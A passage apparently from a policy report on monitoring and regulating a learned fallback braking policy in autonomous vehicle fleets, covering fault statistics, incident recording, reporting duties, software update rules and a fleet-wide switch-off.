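| Weak brakes would be unrecoverable for at most 0.1% of driving time | Simulated faults at each moment of recorded drives | Lower speeds or lengthen gaps |
| The policy fails in at most one of 1,000 activations | The outcome of each activation until someone has recovered the car | Restrict or withdraw the policy |

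A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, covers 40,000 hours a day. At the claimed rates, it would have 146 serious brake faults a year, or one every two and a half days, and 40 false alarms a day. Few of those false alarms would cause a crash, but each would trigger an unnecessary fallback manoeuvre, which exposes people to some risk and, at 40 a day, would soon annoy a city's residents.

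With 146 activations a year, a policy exactly at its limit would have about a 14% chance of at least one failure and a 1% chance of two or more. One failure is therefore a reason to investigate and perhaps restrict the policy, while two in a year are strong evidence that the claim is false. The manufacturer and the regulator should agree on these responses before release, when neither is under pressure to explain a failure away.

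The other indicators give warning before anyone is hurt. One is the share of driving time in which a car could not recover if its brakes were weak. Measuring this requires no real fault, so a fleet this size can do it every day and notice within days if an update makes the cars follow more closely.

Measurements like these require the car to record, for each activation, the policy's observations, the fault estimate, the policy's command, any override by the safety filter, the command that the actuators carried out and the vehicle's response. With all six, an investigator can tell a bad diagnosis from a bad decision. The recording should continue until someone has recovered the car.

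Reporting duties should cover dangerous behaviour as well as crashes. A duty to report only crashes, like the one NHTSA introduced in 2021, would miss the freeway entries on Route 101, which involved no collision. The new UN rules include monitoring and reporting after deployment, and a draft guide on GlobalAutoRegs deals with reportable occurrences. For a learned fallback, these should include:

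- any stop in a live lane
- any wrong diagnosis that led to a fallback manoeuvre or prevented one
- any moment when the safety filter had no safe command available
- any movement after a collision that may have involved a person

After the Cruise case, a regulator should also receive the complete recording, with a written account of the worst thing it shows.

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the fastest safe response is usually to narrow the ODD. Waymo did this for the flooded lanes, tightening its weather limits and updating its maps while it developed a final remedy (NHTSA, 2026). An RL developer has more reason to work this way, because retraining takes time and can have side effects. New limits on speed or weather leave the policy unchanged, so much of the earlier evidence still applies.

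Updates need rules of their own. UN Regulation 156 already requires manufacturers, in countries that apply it, to manage software updates through an audited process and to identify software that affects a vehicle's approval. For a learned fallback, a manufacturer could add four commitments:

- Freeze every release, give it an identifier and record that identifier with each activation.
- Treat any retraining as a new policy that has to pass the fault tests again, however small the intended change.
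- Release the new policy to a few vehicles first, with stated results that would stop the rollout.
- Keep the previous release ready to restore, unless the update was meant to correct a danger in it.

A small rollout will reveal common problems but not rare ones. In a month, 100 cars driving ten hours a day cover 30,000 hours, and the expected number of serious brake faults in that time is 0.3. The manufacturer would probably learn nothing about how the new policy handles such a fault, and would still have to get that evidence from injected faults. It could learn about following distances and about false alarms, since it should see about 30 of them.

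The manufacturer also needs a way to switch off the learned policy across the fleet without stranding every car. That requires a conventional fallback, such as braking gently to a stop in the lane, which engineers keep up to date and test with each release. If they stop testing it because the learned policy has worked well for two years, the cars may have no reliable fallback when they need one.
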